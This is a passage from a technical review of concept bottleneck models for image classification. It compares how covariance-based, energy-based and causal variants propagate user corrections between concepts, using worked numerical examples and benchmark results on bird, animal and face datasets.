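2. The breast logit moves from −0.5 to 4.65.
3. The mean belly logit rises by 3/4 of 5.15, from −0.3 to 3.56.
4. At these means, the probability of a yellow belly rises from 0.43 to 0.97.

If we average over the whole distribution of the belly logit, as the model does when it samples, the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.95. Either way, one answer about the breast makes the model almost certain about the belly.

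The model's joint distribution implies a much smaller change. Among the concept lists the model would sample for this photograph, about 62% of those with a yellow breast also have a yellow belly, so confirming the yellow breast should raise the probability of a yellow belly from 0.45 to about 0.62.

The difference arises because the formula treats the breast logit as if the user had measured it at 4.65, when the user only said "yellow", which is compatible with a wide range of logits. Under the model, a logit of 4.65 or more has a probability of 0.5%, and the average logit among lists with a yellow breast is about 0.9. Drawing many pairs of logits and weighting each pair by the probability it gives to a yellow breast would produce the smaller update. But this is the importance sampling used with the autoregressive model, and it has the same difficulties when the model assigned the correction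 a very low probability.

The larger jump can be useful in practice because users mostly correct mistakes, and a network that got the breast wrong may have misread the whole bird. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also found that higher confidence levels, which allow larger jumps, worked slightly better on CUB. But all birds of a species have the same concept labels in CUB, so one correct answer can rule out many species and settle many other concepts. In data where yellow breasts and yellow bellies only tend to occur together, a probability of 0.95 could be much too high. The number is better understood as the result of a rule that works well on this benchmark than as the chance that the belly is yellow.

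The rule also doesn't account for how surprising a single correction is. If the breast logit were already 4, confirming the yellow breast would move it to 9.15, and the belly logit would again rise by 3.86. Confirming a confident prediction should change very little. This is less of a problem if users start with the most uncertain concepts, as in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' main experiments, or if the amortised model predicts a small variance for concepts it predicts confidently.

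### Relations that a covariance cannot express

A covariance describes a symmetric relation, so it is poorly suited to one-way implications. A bird that is yellow all over must have a yellow belly, but a bird that is not yellow all over may have one too. In the normal distribution, denying a concept shifts the logits of the other concepts as far as confirming it would, but in the opposite direction. If the user had said that the breast was not yellow, the probability of a yellow belly, computed at the mean logit, would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.02.

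The model can approximately represent two concepts that exclude each other. Suppose that "fur" and "scales" each have a probability of 0.5 and their logits have a correlation of −1. If each logit has a variance of 4, the model gives a probability of 0.15 to an animal having both, compared with 0.25 if the concepts were independent. With variances of 100, this probability falls to 0.04. It never reaches zero because the model samples each concept independently given its logit.

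With more than two exclusive concepts, there is a limit to how negatively correlated the logits can all be. If K logits have equal variances and all pairs have the same correlation, that correlation cannot be lower than −1/(K − 1), because the sum of the logits would then have a negative variance. For three colours, the limit is −0.5. If the colours are equally likely and exactly one must be present, a Gaussian model at this limit draws a valid list about 72% of the time, even with very large variances. Its other lists have no colour or two colours. Independent concepts would give a valid list 44% of the time.

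*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025) points out that CUB has 11 mutually exclusive tail colours. If every pair of colours has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −0.1. Confirming a yellow tail would then lower the logit of each other colour by only 0.26 standard deviations. With logit variances of 4, the probability of a brown tail, computed at the mean logit, would fall from 0.5 to 0.37, when it should fall to 0. An amortised covariance can do better if the photograph leaves only two plausible colours, but it doesn't solve the problem in general.

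A simple remedy is to treat tail colour as one variable with 11 possible values. Kalampalikis and colleagues apply a softmax to each group of exclusive concepts, so their probabilities add up to 1. Chen and Zhao (2026) likewise use multi-valued attributes such as "colour" in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. The Gaussian approach could handle such attributes by drawing the logits as before and then choosing one colour from each group.

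Three concepts can be related even when every pair of them is independent. Suppose birds' heads and bodies are each either black or white, with all four combinations equally common. The concepts are "black head", "black body" and "head and body match". Knowing one of them doesn't help predict another, so all the covariances are zero. But any two determine the third. If a user confirms a black head and a match, the body must be black, yet a Gaussian model leaves its probability at 0.5.

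No choice of covariance can fix this, because a normal distribution has no parameters for relations among three or more variables. *Beyond Pairwise Connections* (2025), a study of brain networks, states more generally that means and covariances determine the whole joint distribution only for Gaussian data. An autoregressive model could learn the rule, since its prediction for the third concept can depend on the combination of the first two.

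### Dependence in the means

Even an ordinary positive relation can escape the conditioning formula. Across many photographs, the total covariance of the logits has two parts:

total covariance = average of Σ(x) + covariance of the means μ(x)

Yellow breasts and yellow bellies may be correlated mainly because the network predicts high means for both in photographs of yellow birds and low means for both in those of brown birds. That correlation belongs to the second part, but a correction uses only Σ(x), the covariance for the photograph being corrected. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* mentions this limitation for its unnamed residual variables, and the same reasoning applies to named concepts.

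This behaviour is correct if the network has interpreted the photograph accurately. When the breast and belly are both clearly visible, there may be no remaining dependence through which correcting one could improve the other. It is a problem when the network is confidently wrong. If the network classifies a yellow bird as brown and predicts almost no covariance, correcting the breast colour barely changes the belly prediction, even though the error strongly suggests that the other colours are wrong too.

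The global version has a different weakness. Vandenhirtz and colleagues initialize its covariance from the data, which includes covariance that the means will later explain. If training does not remove that part, the model counts it twice, once in the means and again when it uses a correction to one concept to update the others.

### Memory for many concepts

A covariance matrix for C concepts has C(C + 1)/2 distinct entries, so its size grows quadratically with the number of concepts. CUB has 112 concepts and needs 6,328 entries per image. CIFAR-100 has 892 concepts, about eight times as many, and needs 398,278 entries per image, about 63 times as many. Vandenhirtz and colleagues reduced the number of samples on CIFAR-100 from 100 to 10 to save memory, and they name the quadratic growth as an obstacle to larger concept sets.

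The layer that predicts the covariance grows as well. With 512 image features, a linear layer would need about 3 million weights for CUB and 204 million for the 892 concepts. A global covariance is a single matrix, so it needs no such layer.

Segmentation has a much larger version of this problem because an image can have millions of pixels. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* uses a low-rank covariance,

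Σ = PPᵀ + D,

where P has one row per variable and only r columns, and D is diagonal. With 892 concepts and r = 10, this takes 9,812 numbers. Each column of P describes one pattern in which many logits rise or fall together, such as "more yellow everywhere". An SCBM could use the same form, at the cost of ignoring relations that do not fit a few broad patterns.

The low-rank matrix may also lose more detail than one would expect from r. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) proves that the effective rank of these models, roughly the number of patterns they use, grows more slowly than r. The paper replaces the low-rank matrix with a more flexible generative model that does not have to store the covariance.

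### Adding a covariance to a trained model

In October 2025, Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the post-hoc SCBM for organisations that already have a CBM and may not want to train a new model from scratch, or may no longer have the computing power to do so. It keeps the existing CBM fixed, uses the CBM's concept logits as the means, and trains only a small covariance module with the usual SCBM loss.

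The covariance can change predictions even before anyone makes a correction, because averaging over uncertain logits moves probabilities towards one half. For example, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, but a normal distribution over logits with mean 3 and variance 4 gives an average probability of about 0.87. If the owner switches off the new module, the model makes the same predictions as before. Hoffmann and colleagues see this as an advantage in fields such as medicine, where a regulator may have approved the original model.

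They trained a second version with simulated corrections. For each photograph, the training procedure runs 20 trials, each correcting a random 20% of the concepts, and averages the resulting losses. This directly trains the covariance to make corrections more effective.

The table shows results on CUB with a global covariance. The last two accuracy columns are averages over a series of corrections, starting with the most uncertain concept.

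| Model | Species, no corrections | Species, with corrections | Concepts, with corrections | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% | 98.3% | 2.0 hours |
| SCBM trained from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2.3 hours |
| Post-hoc SCBM | 68.4% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 12 minutes |
| Post-hoc SCBM, simulated corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 98.7% | 3.9 hours |

Adding the module to an existing CBM took twelve minutes of training and gave most of the benefit of an SCBM. This saves time only if the CBM is already trained, because training a CBM and then adding the module takes about as long as training an SCBM directly. The version with simulated corrections takes longer to train than a new SCBM, so its main advantage is that it preserves the original model.

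The averages also don't show that the SCBM trained from scratch was ahead of the simple post-hoc version after the first few corrections. The version with simulated corrections overtook the SCBM trained from scratch on species accuracy only after about 20 concepts had been corrected, and few users would correct that many in one photograph. With an amortised covariance, the overall results were similar, and the SCBM trained from scratch again improved faster at first.

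Training with simulated corrections seems to tie the covariance to one way of setting the corrected logit. Hoffmann and colleagues used probabilities very close to 0 or 1 during training. Using the same rule in the test gave the 97.0% in the table, but the 99% region gave 93.8% and the percentiles 90.4%, both below the plain CBM. In random order, the best rule reached 88.5% in their detailed results, compared with 89.3% for the CBM. They write that both post-hoc versions beat the CBM in that setting, but only the simple one did, with 90.8%. They tested their method only on CUB.

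## Energy functions over inputs, concepts and labels

An energy function scores a whole combination of values at once, so unlike a covariance, it can describe relations among more than two concepts and rule out a combination completely. For example, it can assign a high energy to "fur" together with "scales", or to a black head on a white body combined with the concept "head and body match". Turning energies into probabilities is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible combination.

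### From energies to probabilities

The probability of a combination s is

p(s) = e^(−E(s)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−E(s′)) over all combinations s′.

This formula is the Boltzmann distribution, which comes from physics. The normalising sum Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising the energy of a combination by 1 divides its term in this sum by about 2.7. Adding the same constant to every energy does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between energies.

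Suppose that a model has one class and two concepts, and that it assigns these energies for a particular photograph:

| Yellow breast | Yellow belly | Energy | e^(−energy) | Probability | After a user confirms the yellow breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.44 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2 | 0.301 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

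The four terms add up to 0.833, and dividing each term by this sum gives its probability. A yellow belly has a probability of 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46.

When a user confirms that the breast is yellow, only the two combinations with a yellow breast remain. Their terms add up to 0.383, and dividing by this smaller sum raises the probability of a yellow belly to 0.301/0.383 = 0.79. If the user had said that the breast was not yellow, the probability would have fallen to 0.18.

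Unlike the SCBM, this approach doesn't require choosing a logit for the corrected concept. Exact renormalisation also limits the effect of confirming a confident prediction. If the model gives a yellow breast a probability of 0.99, confirming it can change the probability of a yellow belly by at most 0.01.

With 112 concepts and 200 species, however, Z has about 10³⁶ terms. A computer that evaluated 10¹⁸ terms per second would need about 30 billion years to compute it. Comparing two combinations is easy because Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities, so a model can search for a probable combination without computing its probability.

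### The three energies of the ECBM

The energy-based CBM (ECBM) of Xu and colleagues adds up three kinds of energy:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c Σₖ E_concept(x, cₖ) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

| Energy | What it compares | Terms in its normalising sum on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Class | The photograph and a species | 200 |
| Concept | The photograph and one concept | 2 for each concept |
| Global | All the concepts and a species | About 10³⁶ |

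An image network turns the photograph into a list of features. Each species has a learned vector, and each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent". To compute the class energy, a small network multiplies the image features by the species vector, entry by entry, adds the features to the product, and reduces the result to a single number. The concept energies are computed the same way, with a concept vector in place of the species vector. The global network combines all the concept vectors with the species vector and does not take the photograph as input.

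The class and concept energies are ordinary classifiers in a different notation. A concept has only two possible values, so the Boltzmann formula becomes

p(present | x) = sigmoid( E_concept(x, absent) − E_concept(x, present) ),

and the energy difference is simply the concept's logit. Neither of these energies relates one concept to another. That is the job of the global energy, so what the ECBM learns explicitly about which concepts go together is in the global network.

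### Training against a sample of wrong combinations

Each energy has the usual log loss, which in terms of energies is

loss = E(correct) + ln Σ e^(−E)

The first term lowers the energy of the correct answer. The second raises the energies of all the answers in the sum, especially those that are already low. Xu and colleagues train everything together on the class loss plus 0.3 times the concept losses and 0.3 times the global loss.

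The class and concept losses can use their full sums. For the global loss, negative sampling replaces the full sum with a sum over the correct combination and a limited number of wrong ones. Suppose the correct list of concepts and species has an energy of 1, and 99 sampled wrong combinations have an energy of 6 each. The sum is 0.368 + 99 × 0.0025 = 0.61, which gives the correct combination an estimated probability of 0.60. But if all the unsampled combinations also had an energy of 6, its true probability would be practically zero.

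The sampled loss can train the network to give correct combinations lower energy than the wrong ones in the sample, but the resulting numbers are not probabilities over all combinations. A wrong combination that never appears in the sample may keep a low energy. A random list of 112 concepts rarely resembles a real bird's, so the network learns less from rejecting it than from rejecting a real bird's list with one colour changed.

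### Predicting by searching for low energy

A standard CBM predicts in a single pass through the network. The ECBM runs a small optimisation for every photograph:

1. Give each concept a value between 0 and 1, and give the species weights that add up to 1.
2. For each concept, mix the "present" and "absent" vectors according to its current value. Weight the species vectors in the same way.
3. Compute the total energy.
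4. Adjust the concept values and species weights slightly to reduce the energy, without changing the networks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values settle. Then round each concept to 0 or 1 and choose the species with the largest weight.

Allowing concept values between 0 and 1 makes the search possible, because gradients can show which small changes reduce the energy. However, the networks learn from concepts that are fully present or absent, so the energies for values in between may not be meaningful.

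The search can also settle on the wrong combination. Suppose that, in the yellow-bird example, the energy of an intermediate value is a weighted average of the four energies in the table. If both concepts start at 0.5, they move to 0, where the energy is 1.0, the lowest possible. If both start at 0.6, they move to 1, where the energy is 1.2. Changing either one alone would then increase the energy, so the search stops there and never finds the better combination.

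The final values are not probabilities either. Starting from 0.5, the search ends with a value of 0 for "yellow belly", although the probability of a yellow belly is 0.46. Searching for the best combination loses this uncertainty, and recovering it would require either samples from the distribution or the sum, which takes a lot of computation.

To apply a correction, the model fixes the corrected concept at its true value and repeats the search for everything else. In the example, this search gives a yellow belly as the best completion, but it does not produce the value 0.79. The corrections improved the ECBM's other concept predictions, but its class accuracy stayed below that of a CBM or CEM with the same corrections.

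### The probability of one concept given another

Xu and colleagues also use the energies to answer questions about the model as a whole. For example, if a bird is a Kentucky warbler and has a black bill, how likely is the model to predict a black crown? The first step is to compute the probability of each complete list of concepts given the species, using Bayes' rule:

p(c | y) = Σₓ p(y | c) × p(c₁ | x) × … × p(c₁₁₂ | x) × p(x) / p(y)

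The global energy provides p(y | c), the concept energies provide the probabilities of the concepts, and the class energy provides p(y). The answer is then

p(crown black | bill black, y) = (total probability of lists with both) / (total probability of lists with a black bill).

With 112 concepts, the numerator sums over 2¹¹⁰ lists and the denominator over 2¹¹¹. The sum over x would also cover every possible photograph, so in practice a dataset has to be used instead.

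The formula also assumes that the concepts are independent given the photograph, and that the species depends on the photograph only through the concepts. The ECBM's total energy makes neither assumption, since the global energy links the concepts to one another and the class energy links the photograph directly to the species. The queries therefore use a somewhat different distribution from the one the model uses for predictions and corrections. The class and global energies also come from separate networks, so they may be inconsistent with each other.

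The printed formulas for the queries also need correcting before anyone implements them. They divide by a sum of energies, whereas the paper's definition of p(y | c) divides by a sum of e^(−energy).

Xu and colleagues used a "hard" version in their experiments, which works with zeros and ones. The instructions for their code describe a script that saves the true and predicted concepts and labels, and notebooks that plot the relations. This suggests that the reported probabilities are frequencies among the model's predictions. If a model identified 30 birds as Kentucky warblers, and predicted a black bill for 20 of them and a black crown for 18 of those 20, the probability of a black crown given a black bill and that species would be 0.9. Any CBM can produce such counts, and the paper includes the same charts for a standard CBM and CEM.

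For 20 concepts and the black-and-white warbler, estimates of the probability of one concept given another and the species had an average error of only 0.0096. But all CUB images of a species have the same concept labels, so the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, and knowing another concept, such as bill colour, adds nothing once the species is known. The test therefore can't show whether the model has learned how concepts vary together within a species. Estimates of the corresponding probabilities across all species, which do depend on the other concept, had an average error of 0.0017.

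Such queries are needed because the relations between concepts are hidden in the weights of the global network. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead learns an explicit graph of the concepts and argues that this is easier to visualise and use for corrections.

### Prediction results

Xu and colleagues compared the models on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For CelebA, they used 256 classes and eight attributes as concepts. "All concepts" in the table means the share of images for which a model got every concept right.

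| Dataset | Accuracy of | CBM | ProbCBM | CEM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Individual concepts | 96.4% | 94.6% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| CUB | All concepts | 36.4% | 36.0% | 39.6% | 71.3% |
| CUB | Class | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| AwA2 | All concepts | 80.3% | 71.9% | 79.6% | 85.4% |
| AwA2 | Class | 90.7% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | All concepts | 38.1% | 47.3% | 45.7% | 47.8% |
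| CelebA | Class | 24.6% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 34.3% |

The ECBM got all 112 bird concepts right for 71.3% of the photographs, compared with 39.6% for CEM. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the interactions between concepts that the ECBM learned.

On CUB, though, a model could get complete lists right without modeling these interactions, by identifying the species and copying its concepts from a table. The ECBM's class energy, used alone, identified 82.5% of the birds, so this lookup would have given a correct list for at least 82.5% of the photographs, 11 points more than the ECBM. AwA2 also assigns its attributes to whole classes, and the same method would have reached at least 90.9% there, compared with the ECBM's 85.4%. In CelebA, where the attributes vary between photographs, the ECBM's lead over CEM was only 2.1 points.

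The global energy also seems to do little at prediction time to help the ECBM get every concept right. Its default weight in the search is a hundredth of the other energies' weight. The ECBM got all the concepts right for 67.9% of the birds when this weight was reduced by another factor of 100, and for 68.0% when it was raised to ten times the default. Since the 71.3% appears only at the default setting, the extra three points may come from differences between training runs.

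Training with the global loss could still have improved the shared image features. But the hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues came within about three points of the ECBM on complete lists without such a loss. Much of the gap between the ECBM and the standard CBM may therefore come from how they were trained.

The CUB and AwA2 results can't show whether the ECBM is better than ProbCBM, because Xu and colleagues copied ProbCBM's results from its original paper, which used ResNet18, while the ECBM used the much larger ResNet101. The AwA2 results also cover different concept sets, with 45 attributes for ProbCBM and 85 for the ECBM. On CelebA, where they did not copy the results, ProbCBM was only half a percentage point behind in the share of images with every concept predicted correctly, but 4.4 points behind in class accuracy.

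In a later comparison, Sangwon Kim and colleagues did not find the ECBM's lead in class accuracy. On CUB, the ECBM classified 77.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.3% for ProbCBM and 79.0% for CEM. It also trailed CEM on AwA2 and CelebA. They did not report how often each model predicted all of an image's concepts correctly.

### A test with artificial robots

Datasets with known rules can show what happens when the concepts do not simply follow from the class. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses small images of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. The robots come in every combination of body parts, so a square head, for example, does not imply a particular type of feet. A rule based on several parts determines whether a robot is a Glorp or a Drent.

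With seven concepts taken from this rule, the ECBM classified 87.3% of the robots correctly before any corrections, compared with 86.8% for ProbCBM, 84.5% for the standard CBM and 84.2% for CEM. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%, so the ECBM lost very little accuracy by also learning the concepts.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested an incomplete concept list, in which six specific foot shapes from the training images replaced the distinction between flat and pointy feet. In the test set, 40% of the robots had foot shapes that were not on the list. The ECBM's accuracy fell to 74.0%, while CEM and ProbCBM stayed at about 86%.

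Retraining the ECBM without the concept terms in its loss raised its accuracy by 8 points. The ECBM uses the same image features to recognise concepts and to predict the label directly, and training on an incomplete list of concepts made those features less informative about the label. A hospital with an incomplete list of symptoms could have the same problem, even though the model can predict the diagnosis directly from image features.

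The same benchmark includes Sudoku boards, where a model must check 27 rows, columns and blocks to decide whether the board is valid. The models could leave difficult boards to a person, but had to get 99% of the rest right. On the clearer images, the ECBM could handle 53% of boards without help, compared with 73% to 80% for the other concept-based models. Its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard error of 12 points.

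### Energies and quantised vectors in EQ-CBM

EQ-CBM, which Sangwon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a separate energy for each concept. This energy indicates how well the model's representation of the concept matches typical examples, whereas the ECBM's global energy indicates whether a whole list of concepts fits together.

As in ProbCBM, the model samples a vector v with 16 numbers for each concept. Each concept also has two quantised vectors, q⁺ for "present" and q⁻ for "absent", which are the same for all photographs. These vectors are running averages. If a training photograph shows a yellow belly, the update for that concept is

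new q⁺ = 0.95 × old q⁺ + 0.05 × v,

and otherwise q⁻ moves in the same way.

An energy network compares v with the two quantised vectors and produces a score for each, s⁺ and s⁻. These scores give both a concept probability and an energy:

p(present) = e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻))

energy = −ln( e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻) )

| s⁺ | s⁻ | Probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | −4.05 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.95 | −1.05 |

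The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, while the energy also depends on how high they are. Two photographs can therefore have the same probability of a yellow belly but different energies, and the one with the higher energy has a vector that is less typical of the training data. In principle, a high energy could warn a user that an image is unfamiliar.

Here the normalising sum is an integral over all possible 16-number vectors, which would also take too much computation. EQ-CBM avoids computing it by using Langevin sampling, which starts from a random vector and takes 20 steps towards lower energy, adding some noise at each step. Training then lowers the energy of vectors from real photographs and raises the energy of the sampled ones. If the network has wrongly given low energy to a region of unrealistic vectors, the steps tend to lead there, and training raises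 the energy of that region.

Sangwon Kim and colleagues also define an uncertainty score, which simplifies to

u = 1 / ( 1/√(p(1 − p)) − 1 ),

where p is the concept probability. The score is 1 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Both rows of the table have a u of 0.27, so the score ignores the extra information in the energy. In one of their examples, the upper tail of a California gull is out of view and has a high u. This is a sensible warning, but the concept probability alone would have given the same one.

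For each concept, EQ-CBM selects a quantised vector and passes it to a linear label predictor. If this vector is always q⁺ or q⁻, it encodes only whether the concept is present, as in a hard CBM, and can leak less information than ProbCBM's sampled vectors. However, the energy has no term linking concepts, so correcting the breast colour does not change the prediction for the belly.

On CUB, EQ-CBM identified 79.3% of the birds, and its lead over CEM's 79.0% is within the margin of error. Removing the energy component reduced its accuracy to 78.3%, while removing the running averages reduced it to 23.7%, so the running averages seem to matter much more than the energy component.

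The lead was much larger on CelebA (56.6% against 42.6% for CEM), even though both models got about 90% of the individual concepts right. Sangwon Kim and colleagues tested the effect of removing components only on CUB, so it is unclear which component produced this gain.

They also tested the models on birds with new backgrounds. EQ-CBM was the most accurate with both black backgrounds and random scenes, and they concluded that the ECBM relied more on the background. In a similar earlier test, Xu and colleagues found that the ECBM identified 58.4% of the birds, compared with 51.8% for a standard CBM, a figure they took from the paper by Koh and colleagues.

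### Energy functions for generating images

The later *Energy-Based Conceptual Diffusion Model* extends the energy-based approach to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. When such a model generates an image of a nighthawk, the method estimates the probability of concepts such as "black bill" and "brown crown". A user can then correct a concept, for example by changing a black crown to a brown one.

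*CoCo-Bot* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) adds a concept bottleneck to an existing image generator. Earlier bottlenecks for generators often passed on extra visual information alongside the concepts, which made it harder to tell what the concepts contributed. CoCo-Bot passes all information through the named concepts. A revised version appeared in September 2025 as *EnCoBo* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

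Energies suit this task because they are easy to combine. If one energy is low for smiling faces and another is low for faces with glasses, their sum is low for smiling faces with glasses. A generator can follow the gradient of this sum towards such an image without computing the normalising constant.

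## Correlation, cause and what a correction should change

CBM researchers use the word "intervention" for two different kinds of edit. When a user changes a bird's crown from black to brown in a classifier, they are usually reporting what the photograph shows. The correction is evidence about the bird in the photograph, so the model should use it to revise any other predictions that may be wrong. When a user makes the same change in an image generator, they want a different bird, which raises the causal question of what else would differ if the crown were brown.

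### Observing a cough and causing one

Suppose a model estimates from a chest scan x that a patient has lung cancer with a probability of 0.1. Patients with lung cancer cough with a probability of 0.8, and other patients with a probability of 0.2. If a doctor reports that this patient coughs, the model should condition on the report:

p(cancer | x, cough) = p(cancer and cough | x) / p(cough | x) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

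If dust in the room makes the patient cough, the cough says nothing about cancer, and the probability should stay at 0.1. This is a causal intervention, written do(cough). Computing its effects requires a causal graph, which has an arrow from each concept to its direct effects. The direct causes of a concept are its parents, and the joint distribution is a product with one factor per concept:

p(c₁, …, c_K | x) = Πⱼ p(cⱼ | parents of cⱼ, x)

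A causal intervention on concept i deletes that concept's factor, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and keeps all the others:

p(other concepts | x, do(cᵢ = 1)) = Πⱼ≠ᵢ p(cⱼ | parents of cⱼ, x), with cᵢ = 1

| What happens | Probability of cancer | Probability of a cough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| A doctor reports a cough | 0.31 | 1 |
| Dust causes a cough | 0.10 | 1 |
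| A doctor reports cancer | 1 | 0.80 |
| Something causes cancer | 1 | 0.80 |

The two calculations agree when the user sets the cause and differ when the user sets the effect.

Mixing them up can mislead people. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) point out that if a model lists "cough" among its reasons for diagnosing lung cancer, readers could conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk. The paper also distinguishes both calculations from counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient would have coughed without the cancer, which require more detailed knowledge of the causal mechanisms.

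### A tumour and its threshold flag

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour, and doctors judge its response to treatment by comparing two MRI scans. Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a CBM that follows the official criteria for this. A network estimates the tumour's size in both scans, and fixed formulas compute the rest:

volume change = 100 × (follow-up volume − baseline volume) / baseline volume

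progression flag = 1 if the change is at least 40%, otherwise 0

(The flag also requires a baseline volume of at least 0.5 cm³.)

Suppose the baseline volume is known to be 10 cm³, and the model estimates the follow-up volume at 13 cm³ with a standard deviation of 2 cm³. The estimated change is 30%, so the flag is 0. A radiologist studies the scans and changes the flag to 1. If the radiologist is right, the follow-up volume must be at least 14 cm³. Conditioning a normal distribution on this raises the expected volume from 13 to 15.3 cm³.

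Forcing the flag to 1 would leave the volume at 13 cm³, because changing the recorded flag does not change the tumour's size. If the radiologist corrects the volume to 15 cm³ instead, the change becomes 50% and the flag becomes 1 under either reading.

TRACE passes corrections only from measurements to the quantities computed from them. This works well if the user corrects a measurement. For one patient with a growing tumour, the model predicted that the tumour had disappeared. Correcting two volumes updated the percentages and flags, and the model then predicted progression.

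However, correcting a flag leaves the measurements unchanged, so the label predictor receives a flag and a volume that contradict each other. Tarek and colleagues replaced between one and eight randomly chosen concepts with their true values. Macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight, averaged 0.39 with these corrections and 0.48 without them. It fell below the uncorrected score once they corrected more than two concepts. They attribute this to inconsistencies between the measurements, percentages and flags. Conditioning would have revised the measurements to fit the flags.

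Correcting the most useful concepts first gave an average of 0.58. But the concepts were ranked by the effect of correcting each one in the same test patients, and a doctor could not know those effects in advance.

### The objection to covariance models

The SCBM conditions on a correction using a learned covariance. De Felice and colleagues object that the covariance captures associations rather than causes, so a correction can also change concepts linked to the corrected one only by a spurious correlation. Their model, C²BM, passes a correction only to the effects of the corrected concept.

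De Felice and colleagues are right that the covariance between two logits cannot show whether the first concept causes the second, the second causes the first, a third factor causes both, or the training photographs happened to combine them. An amortised SCBM can at least adapt its covariance to each image, but they compared C²BM only with the global version.

A correction need not change only the corrected concept's effects. A yellow breast does not cause a yellow belly, since both come from the bird's species. If a correction changed only effects, correcting the breast would leave the belly unchanged, as in a standard CBM. De Felice and colleagues treat replacing a concept with its true value as a special case of a causal intervention. But the concept already had that value when someone took the photograph, so the value is also evidence about the concept's causes and their other effects.

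C²BM illustrates a possible drawback of the rule. One of its test cases is Asia, a small medical network in which lung cancer or tuberculosis can cause both breathlessness and an abnormal X-ray. When the model predicts breathlessness, it discards the X-ray concept because an abnormal X-ray does not cause breathlessness. But a doctor who confirms an abnormal X-ray would still expect breathlessness to be more likely.

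Some concepts are linked by their meanings, and these links are neither causal nor spurious. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) arranges concepts by meaning, so that suppressing "animal" also suppresses "dog". This correction is valid in any dataset because every dog is an animal, even though being an animal does not cause anything to be a dog.

De Felice and colleagues found that, after the same corrections, C²BM predicted the remaining concepts and the label more accurately than the SCBM and other models. They attribute this partly to C²BM ignoring spurious correlations. However, they corrected concepts from the top of the causal graph downwards and measured accuracy only on concepts further down, so a model gained nothing in this test by using an effect to revise its prediction of the cause.

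The order matters for another reason. Suppose that the corrected set S contains every cause of every concept in it. The probability of the corrected values is then the product of exactly those factors that a causal intervention would delete, so

p(other concepts | x, S) = p(other concepts | x, do(S)).

Once a user has corrected all the upper levels, conditioning and causal intervention give the same answer. C²BM may simply have learned a better joint distribution for these datasets than the Gaussian model did.

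### When the data shift

A spurious correlation helps as long as it holds where people use the model. De Felice and colleagues tested what happens when it no longer holds, using models that had to predict whether a coloured handwritten digit was odd, with its number and colour as concepts. In the training images, all odd digits were green and all even ones were red or blue. In the test images, the even digits were green.

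An illegible green digit is certain to be odd under the training colours, but the same inference is always wrong under the test colours. For colourings between these extremes, guessing "odd" for an illegible green digit is better than guessing at random as long as more than half of the green digits are odd. When a digit is easy to read, its colour adds nothing, and relying on it only risks an error.

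All the models, including C²BM, learned the shortcut and did badly at first. When De Felice and colleagues corrected the number, C²BM's accuracy rose to about 90%, while the other models improved much less. C²BM's graph had no arrow from colour to oddness, whereas the other models' label predictors received the colour directly.

This is good evidence against letting a label predictor use every concept. It is weaker evidence against modelling covariance between concepts, because the test did not measure whether correcting the number made the predicted colour worse. An SCBM that had learned the training colours might change green to red or blue when the number is corrected to 4, which would be the error described in the objection.

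Causal relations can shift too. If more patients take cough medicine, lung cancer will cause less coughing. By contrast, the correlation between a warbler's yellow breast and yellow belly should hold in another forest, although neither causes the other. Prediction depends on whether a relation is stable, and knowing that it is causal is one reason to expect stability.

Defenders of correlational models can therefore reply that a correction is evidence, that conditioning is the right way to use evidence, and that they can re-estimate the covariance if the data change. Re-estimation is quick with the post-hoc SCBM, though it would require labelled examples from the new setting. The reply does not help with hypothetical questions, because answering them from a covariance requires further assumptions about causes.

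### Structural equations in C²BM

C²BM computes the concepts in causal order:

1. An encoder turns the input into a separate vector uᵢ for each concept. The vector stands for everything that affects the concept apart from its parents.
2. Concepts without parents get their probabilities directly from their vectors.
3. For every other concept, a small network turns uᵢ into one weight for each parent.
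4. The concept's probability is a function of the weighted sum of its parents' probabilities. The label works in the same way.

For breathlessness, for example, a simplified version of the equation is

p(breathless) = sigmoid( w₁ × p(bronchitis) + w₂ × p(cancer or tuberculosis) ).

If the parents' weights are 1 and 3 and their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of breathlessness is sigmoid(1.5), or 0.82. When a user confirms cancer, the second parent, its probability becomes 1 and the probability of breathlessness rises to 0.98. Correcting breathlessness would not change either parent's probability.

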